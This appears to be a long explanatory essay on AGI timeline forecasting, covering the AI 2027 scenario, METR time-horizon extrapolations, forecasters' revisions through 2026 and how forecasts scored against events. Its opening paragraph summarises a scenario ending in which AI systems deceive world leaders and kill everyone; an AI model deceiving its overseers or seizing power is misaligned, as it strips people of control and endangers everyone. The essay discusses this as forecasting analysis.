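The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose AI agents automate first programming and then AI research during 2027. Each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, which the authors call an intelligence explosion. In one ending, the AIs deceive the world's leaders and kill everyone by the mid-2030s. In the other, people keep control of AI, but power passes to a small group of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

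Scott Alexander, a co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the project began in summer 2024, but had moved to 2028 by publication. Other authors had medians between the late 2020s and the early 2030s, and the team as a whole never had a median of 2027. The team kept 2027 for the scenario because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, with roughly a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

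A forecaster's most likely year often comes before their median, as with the imaginary forecaster whose median was 2040. Many readers took the title "AI 2027" for a confident prediction. In January 2026 the authors published a clarification saying, according to Longterm Wiki, that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

### From METR's time horizon to a date

The AI 2027 scenario was nearly finished before METR published its time-horizon trend, but the accompanying forecasting model starts from that trend. The authors extend it to the task length they think an AI must handle to replace programmers. Their original milestone was a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as an AI that does the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. They now mostly use a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which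 is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

If the horizon is h today and doubles every d months, it reaches length L after

d × log₂(L / h) months

Suppose that in April 2026 the best model completes one-hour tasks 80% of the time, the success rate the team uses here, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow 2,000-fold to reach tasks that take a person a year. That is about 11 doublings, or 44 months at four months each, which gives late 2029. Other doubling times and required lengths give these dates:

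| Doubling time | One month | One year | Three years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Sep 2028 | Nov 2029 | Jun 2030 | Feb 2032 |
| 5.5 months | Aug 2029 | Apr 2031 | Jan 2032 | Apr 2034 |
| 7 months | Jul 2030 | Aug 2032 | Jul 2033 | Jul 2036 |

The required length is a guess, and Kokotajlo has wondered whether it should be a month or 100 years. With a four-month doubling time, that 1,200-fold difference moves the date by less than three and a half years.

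The authors also think that each doubling may take less time than the one before. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. It would reach one year in mid-2028 and 100 years about six months later, so the choice of required horizon would hardly change the forecast date. Kokotajlo reported in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that replacing his accelerating curve with steady doubling moved his date for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. With steady doubling at the faster recent rate, about every four months, the date was 2030.

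The last step accounts for AI speeding up AI research. If AI made overall progress 1.5 times as fast throughout, the 44 months in the first calculation would shrink to 29. Faster programming alone has a smaller effect, because researchers must still wait for their experiments to run. If programming takes half of a project's time and experiments take the other half, programming ten times faster makes the project only about 1.8 times as fast. The model therefore tracks a second skill, "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. When an AI matches the best human researcher at this too, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher and can do AI research without people.

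### Criticism of the model and the authors' reply

The main technical criticism, which appeared on online forums in 2025, was that the model's design reflected what its authors already believed. Someone who doubted that an intelligence explosion was near would find little in the model to change their mind. For example, if the best AI's horizon were one minute instead of one hour, but the first doubling still took four months, the accelerating curve would reach a one-year horizon only about six months later. That forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed curve than on the measurements.

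The authors replied that they expected growth to speed up because the doubling time had already fallen to about four months in 2024 and 2025, and because AI would help with research before it could replace programmers. They also argued that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point shoot up to infinity. That argument seems sound, but it doesn't show when the upturn will come. In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of the upturn, since progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and a burst of spending on one kind of training could explain it.

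The authors later found serious mistakes in the original model. It assumed, without their realising it, that software research doesn't get harder as it advances, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation. With Lifland's settings, the corrected model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model's accelerating-growth version had. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research, one from including the computing power that experiments need, and one from slower projected growth in computing power and staff. The last came from new parameter values, partly because METR's 80% horizon had grown more slowly than expected.

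Some people who worked on AI 2027 had doubted its fast timeline from the start. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that contributed to the project, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought. Gary Marcus rejected the whole exercise, repeating in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* his view that AI 2027 was fiction rather than science and that such stories help AI companies raise money.

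### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The team's published medians refer to different milestones, so only rows of this table with the same milestone are directly comparable:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
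| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(Lifland's own December figure was mid-2032; the April update gives it as early 2032.)

By November 2025 Kokotajlo had said publicly that his dates had moved later, and Marcus welcomed him as a fellow sceptic about AGI this decade. The AI Futures Project explained the move in detail when it published its model at the end of December, and said that corrections to the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The dates were very uncertain. Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085.

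Three months later both men moved to earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists four main reasons. The team had switched to a new version of METR's time horizon and added three recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the required horizon from three years to one. In the table of simple extrapolations, Kokotajlo's two changes bring the date forward by about two years, mostly because of the shorter doubling time. The update also mentions the rapid growth in Anthropic's revenue and the team's estimate that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

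The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came in August and moved the dates slightly earlier. It describes its evidence as better because the model now also used AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI helps their staff.

On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) presented January coverage of the team's later dates as Kokotajlo's current view, although he had twice moved his dates earlier since January. The article also said that his median for AGI had gone from 2027 to 2034. His median when AI 2027 was published was 2028, and Antena 3's January report had given 2034 as the date for superintelligence, not AGI.

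Four weeks after that article, the authors brought their dates forward again, this time by much more. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's rate of progress, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main findings, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on an internal index that combines many tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

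In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) noted that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

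They reached these dates by several methods, most of which gave results between early 2027 and mid-2028. The earliest, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress 1.7-fold, which were rare in a model whose typical runs had just proved wrong. Several of the other methods also used data about Anthropic, so they are not independent checks. The authors warned that they had worked quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

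### FutureSearch's fifteen forecasters

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares how 15 forecasters changed their dates for AGI between 2023 and April 2026. It covers only forecasters who had published at least two dated forecasts with some indication of uncertainty. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Cotra, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Metaculus community. FutureSearch defines AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

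Between 2023 and early 2025, most of these forecasters moved their dates earlier, though the researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception. During 2025, most of those who revised moved their dates later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised moved their dates earlier.

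To make this comparison, FutureSearch accepted some definitions of AGI that only roughly matched its own, assigned every forecast to one of four dates, and left out people who rarely publish numbers. The 15 are not fully independent, since FutureSearch itself, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen all worked on AI 2027. Still, the pattern is too regular to be accidental. If ten forecasters revised independently and each was equally likely to move either way, all ten would move earlier only about one time in a thousand.

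### Why forecasters shouldn't know which way they will move

A consistent forecaster's current probability is an average of the probabilities she might hold after hearing the next piece of news, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 50% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise her figure to 90%. If no breakthrough comes, her figure must fall to 40%, because

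0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%

If she expected her figure to rise whatever happened, the average would be above 50%, and she should already have raised it. FutureSearch states the rule as "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update."

That is too strong if taken literally. The forecaster in the example is 80% sure that her next revision will be downwards, but she can't expect a change on average, because the rare rise would be four times as large as the common fall. The rule also applies only to probabilities, so a consistent forecaster's median can move a year later every year, as in the example of the radioactive atom.

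Kokotajlo came close to breaking the rule in December 2025. He wrote that he had private information pointing to earlier dates and expected his next revision to move that way, but he left his median unchanged. Perhaps he already believed in a slightly earlier date than he published, and was waiting until he could put a number on it. FutureSearch's comparison includes a similar admission from its author about his own next revision. In both cases, readers would have learned more from a forecast that already included the expected change.

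The rule allows forecasters to move together, since the same surprise can affect them all, but moves that people could have predicted from earlier ones count against them. The reversals in 2025 and 2026 are mildly reassuring because anyone who had assumed in December 2025 that dates would keep getting later would have been wrong. The AI Futures Project then moved its dates earlier three times in a row, but if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

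Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that many forecasters had been too slow to revise their forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he agrees that dates should be earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting. Waiting for METR was reasonable up to a point, because an outside investigation is more credible than a company's account of itself. But forecasters who thought Anthropic's figure might well be right should have moved their dates part of the way when it appeared.

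### Shared evidence, shared data or copying

New evidence was probably the main reason forecasts moved in early 2026. Coding agents had become much more useful within a few months, and forecasters could see this in their own work as well as in benchmarks and company revenues. The moves in 2025 are harder to explain this way. The AI Futures Project changed its dates mostly because it had found flaws in its own model, which most other forecasters had never used. Malcolm Murray, a risk management expert, told reporters that many people had pushed their forecasts later because they had realized how uneven AI's abilities were. Forecasters may therefore have moved in the same direction for different reasons, or some may have followed Kokotajlo.

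Many of these forecasts draw on METR's work. The AI Futures Project called METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about automated coding, and others extend the same trend. Cotra and Nikola Jurkovic, two more of FutureSearch's 15 forecasters, now work at METR. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that several well-known forecasts inherit the same flaw from METR's data, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of research task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

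Revisions to METR's time horizon could be used to measure this dependence. The AI Futures Project named METR's new version as one of its reasons for earlier dates, although changing the test did not make AI more capable. In the weeks after METR corrects its figures, a researcher could compare forecasters who rely on METR's series with those who rely on other evidence, such as revenue. If only the first group changes its dates, the series is causing the change, but if the second group changes its dates just as much, it is probably following the first.

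Forecasters also openly pay attention to one another. In April the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the views of AI company researchers who expected automated research even sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one. This is sensible, but two forecasters can each influence the other. Suppose one sees new evidence and moves their forecast two years earlier, the other sees no evidence, and each also moves by half of the other's total change. The first forecast ends up two years and eight months earlier, and the second one year and four months earlier.

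Many people reconsidered their dates within two weeks in November 2026, most of them in response to a single METR investigation of one company, which is an unusually narrow basis for so many revisions. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. The public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence for some of its key findings, so outsiders could not check them. When METR recalculated the speed-up with different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, its own contribution ranges from a factor of about 1.1, which is hardly noticeable, to about 2.5. If the low figure is right, everyone who relied on the report made the same mistake of revising their dates too far.

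Better records would help separate the causes of joint revisions. As soon as a report like METR's appears, forecasters could record the date they would give before considering other forecasters' views, with their reasons, and later publish it next to the date they settle on. If the first dates had already moved closer together, the report would be the likely cause. If the dates converged only later, forecasters probably influenced one another, by copying or through good arguments, and their reasons should help show which.

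Separate measurements of AI's progress would also help, but they may become harder to get. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have more or less given up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much to build and to test on people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a November METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Data on real work inside AI companies, such as the OpenAI figures that Naam uses, could fill part of the gap. They also point towards slower progress than METR's report does, which gives forecasters who shortened their timelines in November a reason to reverse part of that change.

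## How forecasts scored against events in 2025 and 2026

Many of the forecasters who shortened their AGI timelines in November 2026, along with people who expect AGI much later, have also forecast test scores, company revenues and other events due in 2025 or 2026. These forecasts can be checked years before the AGI timelines can. Most groups underestimated AI's progress on at least some of these measures. Members of a group often made the same mistake, so averaging their forecasts did little to correct it.

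### Olympiad gold at 2.3%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with the answers to 38 of its 172 questions, those that now have answers. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

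Language models also did better than expected on three other tests. The table shows the chance that each group gave to the result that occurred:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

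If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But the same improvement in language models drove all four. If a single development had settled all four questions, the chance could have been as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters' record is still poor, but it is closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

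Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress on some climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. Anyone who had learned from the AI questions to expect faster progress than these groups forecast would have done even worse on the climate questions.

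### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They therefore came close to the stereotype of the AI enthusiast. These were their median forecasts:

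| Measure | Known at the start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
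| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The enthusiasts forecast the RE-Bench and FrontierMath results well, and their misses on the other tests were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. But they expected only about half the revenue the companies achieved, and they greatly overestimated how much the public would worry.

Whether forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic about SWE-bench Verified depends on the source used for the outcome. Epoch AI's figure of 80.9% makes them too optimistic. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) reports that scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, which would make them too pessimistic. Epoch AI's figure is the safer one for the end of 2025 because it matches the survey question, while the article names no model or month for its figure.

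Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate overall. Similarly, in the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-term risks. People who agree about test scores can still disagree by decades about AGI. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree mainly about how much good test results reveal about the ability to do real work.

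### The LEAP panel and Todd's review

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. He was scoring himself as well as others. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and of the five formal forecasts he reviews, he counts three as within his stated range and two as much too slow. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and several were not due until the end of 2026 or later. He had argued that AGI might arrive by 2030, which gave him a reason to favor this conclusion, but most of his examples are easy to check against other sources.

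Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score had already reached about 40% by the end of 2025. Months earlier, the AI Digest's readers, who were also well informed, had forecast almost exactly that score for the end of 2025.

By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%, according to Todd, who doesn't say which version of the test he means. Epoch AI, which runs the test, published a corrected set of problems in June after finding errors in 42% of the originals. The earlier score of 40% and the 94% may therefore come from partly different questions, but the corrections alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

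The reported results for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, are harder to reconcile. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 14% on the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score was for the 15 problems from the third quarter of 2025, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025 but doesn't explain the figure. It would be eight problems out of 15, so he may be using a later result on the same set. The median forecast was far too low in either case. With only 15 problems, though, each is worth almost seven percentage points, and earlier models had between them already solved three.

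LEAP also asked for forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's median forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year. Todd says AI reached three hours in April, presumably because Anthropic had announced the model that month. His own forecast was six hours, and in October he thought it was on track.

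Revenue also exceeded forecasts for 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. But Todd's median forecast of $225 billion, for a broader group of companies, may prove too high.

### An error that averaging can't remove

These groups were large enough for individual mistakes to cancel out, but averaging does not remove an error that all the members share. The 2025 revenue forecast seems to have contained a large shared error. Actual revenue was 90% higher than the median forecast of the 421 respondents. If each respondent had been wrong by a factor of about two, independently and as often too high as too low, the median would typically have missed by about 4%.

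Part of the shared error came from the questionnaire, which gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the questionnaire's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold. Many respondents said they were extrapolating from past growth of two to three times a year, so they shared a method as well as a starting point.

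Todd describes two of his mistakes that other forecasters may well have shared. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. While scores are low, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, but a forecaster can easily expect another two-point gain and predict 12%.

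In the persuasion tournament, the groups' median forecasts were more accurate than a typical member's by about one standard deviation, so members must have made many errors that others didn't share. The medians still did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, but that rule had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

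The outcomes are also correlated, which limits what anyone can learn from the scores. The same models raised the results on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, so a forecaster who misjudged how fast models would improve would miss on all three. If progress had slowed in 2025, the cautious forecasters would probably have scored better on most of these questions.

### Claims that came too early

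Company leaders erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026). Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce that year. In the fourth, from 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

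This is weak evidence about company leaders in general. The site lists no author, uses language models to check its verdicts, and picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than most. Some of the claims are also too vague to grade with confidence. AI 2027 predicted that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025, and its authors graded the passage containing that prediction as fairly accurate. AI Forecast Ledger marks a similar claim by Altman as missed.

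Todd judges the leaders less harshly. He thinks anyone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Taking up to three times as long adds at most a year to a six-month promise, but it can add several years to a longer forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, Amodei said in early 2025 that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two to three years, and Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Neither deadline has passed, but if the same stretching applied, Amodei's two to three years could mean anything from two to nine.

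Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on the wider economy so far. Todd wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably continue as normal for a while, and he now finds no large effect on growth or total employment. Low adoption is consistent with this. In nearly every business department, fewer than one company in ten uses AI agents, according to The Decoder's summary of Stanford's report.

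Some jobs can change a lot even when the overall effect is small. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. AI is an obvious possible cause because it is especially good at programming, but some LEAP panelists blamed the wider economy for weak hiring of beginners. The panel underestimated AI's programming scores but still expected the hiring slump to last. Its median expert expected people with up to a year of experience to make up about 7% of new hires at large technology companies through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023.

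### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

AI 2027 made many dated predictions, which its authors have since checked against events. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast each measure moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means the same speed and 0.5 means half. Its overall estimate for 2025 is about 0.65.

That figure depends on how they combine 15 predictions, seven of which concern computing power. Averaging within each subject first gives a harsher grade, 0.58 to 0.66. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but they sensibly reject this method because it gives computing power too much weight.

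The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted speed when compared with what the scenario's underlying model should have shown, but at 0.66 times when compared with the published graph, which contained an error. The graph is the stricter standard because it is the prediction readers saw.

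By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of that rise may come from a change of method, since the project had dropped several older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores. The project also admitted that the scenario was clearly wrong in several places. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and it assumed that AI companies would be more secure against hackers than they were. The largest error was about public attention to AI, though the project suspects it chose a poor survey to measure this.

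At three-quarters of the scenario's speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This projection assumes that events will keep following the same path at a constant rate, which is a strong assumption for a scenario about accelerating progress. Grades based on estimates of AI's effect on research can also change quickly. In August, the measure furthest behind the scenario was how much AI speeds up AI research. Three months later, after METR's investigation of Anthropic, the authors judged that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead.

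A speed below 1 means that AI 2027 predicted events too early, as one would expect from a deliberately fast scenario. Todd still calls it one of the most accurate forecasts. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

According to Todd, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The seven Millennium Prize Problems each carried a million-dollar prize, and six are still officially open. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the six, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids.

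Other forecasters had also thought this unlikely so soon. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy".

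Nobody has yet formally validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and Todd expects this could take several years. In October OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many include proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A computer check shows that a proof follows from its starting assumptions, but people still have to confirm that it answers the original question. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, but the headline of the Economist article he links to attributes that claim to OpenAI.

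If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the researchers' median forecast will have been about 28 years too late. A median still leaves some chance of an earlier date. Someone who gave the event the same chance every year, with a median 30 years away, would have given it about a 4% chance of happening by September 2026. Events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen, but this miss would be in the same direction as most of the others.

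The researchers' answers were odd even before OpenAI's announcement. The same survey put high-level machine intelligence in 2042 and the solution of a famous mathematics problem in 2054, although high-level machine intelligence covers every task, including solving such problems. Since the 2023 survey, the date for the mathematics problem had moved four years later, from 2050, while the date for high-level machine intelligence had moved five years earlier, from 2047.

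### "AGI 2027" and other forecasts without a test

The investor Nathan Benaich ends his annual review of AI with predictions for the next 12 months. In *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), he promises to grade the new predictions, as he has done before. State of AI Report (2026) records two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the ten made in 2025. The last of the new predictions reads only "AGI 2027", but most of them describe events that people could recognise, such as an AI-led cyberattack that steals a leading laboratory's complete model.

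Lee's Korean analysis, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), asks how anyone will grade the AGI 2027 prediction. Benaich's rule is to grade a prediction with several conditions on all of them rather than the easiest, but the AGI 2027 prediction has no conditions. Lee contrasts it with two forecasts that define their milestones: the AI Futures Project's automated coder, and LEAP's AGI, which must meet a high standard in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. Testing LEAP's definition directly would take an enormous study. Panelists' opinions will settle the question instead, but the panelists will at least all be judging the same thing.

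Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that some company will announce AGI by the end of 2027, a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by then, and a 3% chance that it will meet LEAP's definition. If he predicts only "AGI 2027" and grades himself afterwards, he has, by his own estimate, a 60% chance of being able to claim success. A reader who had LEAP's definition in mind would then credit him with predicting something he gave a 3% chance.

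Such a claim could arise from results like GPT-6 Astra's. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Marcus disputed that it is.

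The higher score, 99.9%, is defensible because people use a model together with the software around it. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that Astra could do an accountant's job for a year, or do it at a reasonable price. The result does little to show whether Astra meets LEAP's definition. Under "AGI 2027", Benaich could cite the test's name and the 99.9% as evidence that AGI had arrived early, while a critic could cite the 62.7% as evidence that it hadn't arrived.

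Some forecasts depend on what companies choose to say. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected one or more AI companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they had created AGI. That is easy to check, but a company could make it true just by issuing a press release. Companies can also make a forecast impossible to score. The AI Digest's respondents gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from AI persuasion in 2025, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April.

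When a forecast lacks a test, someone other than the forecaster can supply one, preferably before the result is known. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates Anthropic's forecast in a form that events could prove wrong, and gives that version about a 6% chance of coming true. It also asks for predictions about earlier steps, so that people could notice sooner if the forecast was going wrong. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the 2024 essay of that name, which predicted AGI by 2027. It grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided, and lists the evidence that would change each verdict. Benaich could do something similar by publishing his definition before 2027 begins.

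## Why expectations of catastrophe attract belief

Forecasts of AGI often include predictions about what it will do, and some of them predict disaster, as AI 2027 does in one of its two endings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics often respond by explaining why such forecasts appeal to people, for example because frightening stories spread easily or because religions have long predicted the end of the world. Those explanations may well be right, but they don't settle whether the forecasts are true.

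Suppose a listener gives an AI catastrophe this century a 5% chance, then raises this to 10% when she hears that many clever people expect one. Later she decides these people would have believed the story whether or not it was true, because it is gripping. Their belief is then no evidence either way, so she should return to 5%. To go below 5%, she would need an argument about AI itself. Likewise, someone who learns that people dismiss catastrophes because they hate thinking about them has no reason to raise their estimate above what it was before they heard those dismissals.

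### Why a detailed story seems likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a study of 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. They estimated the chances of several events in 1983. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the US and the Soviet Union. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both events happen. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Judging a combination more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

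The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving it a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people more naturally judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for both events together. Motives have a similar effect. Two groups of students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation. One group's list included the possibility that a businessman had killed an employee, while the other's said he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. The second group thought their version more likely than the first group thought theirs, even though the first version covered a killing for any reason.

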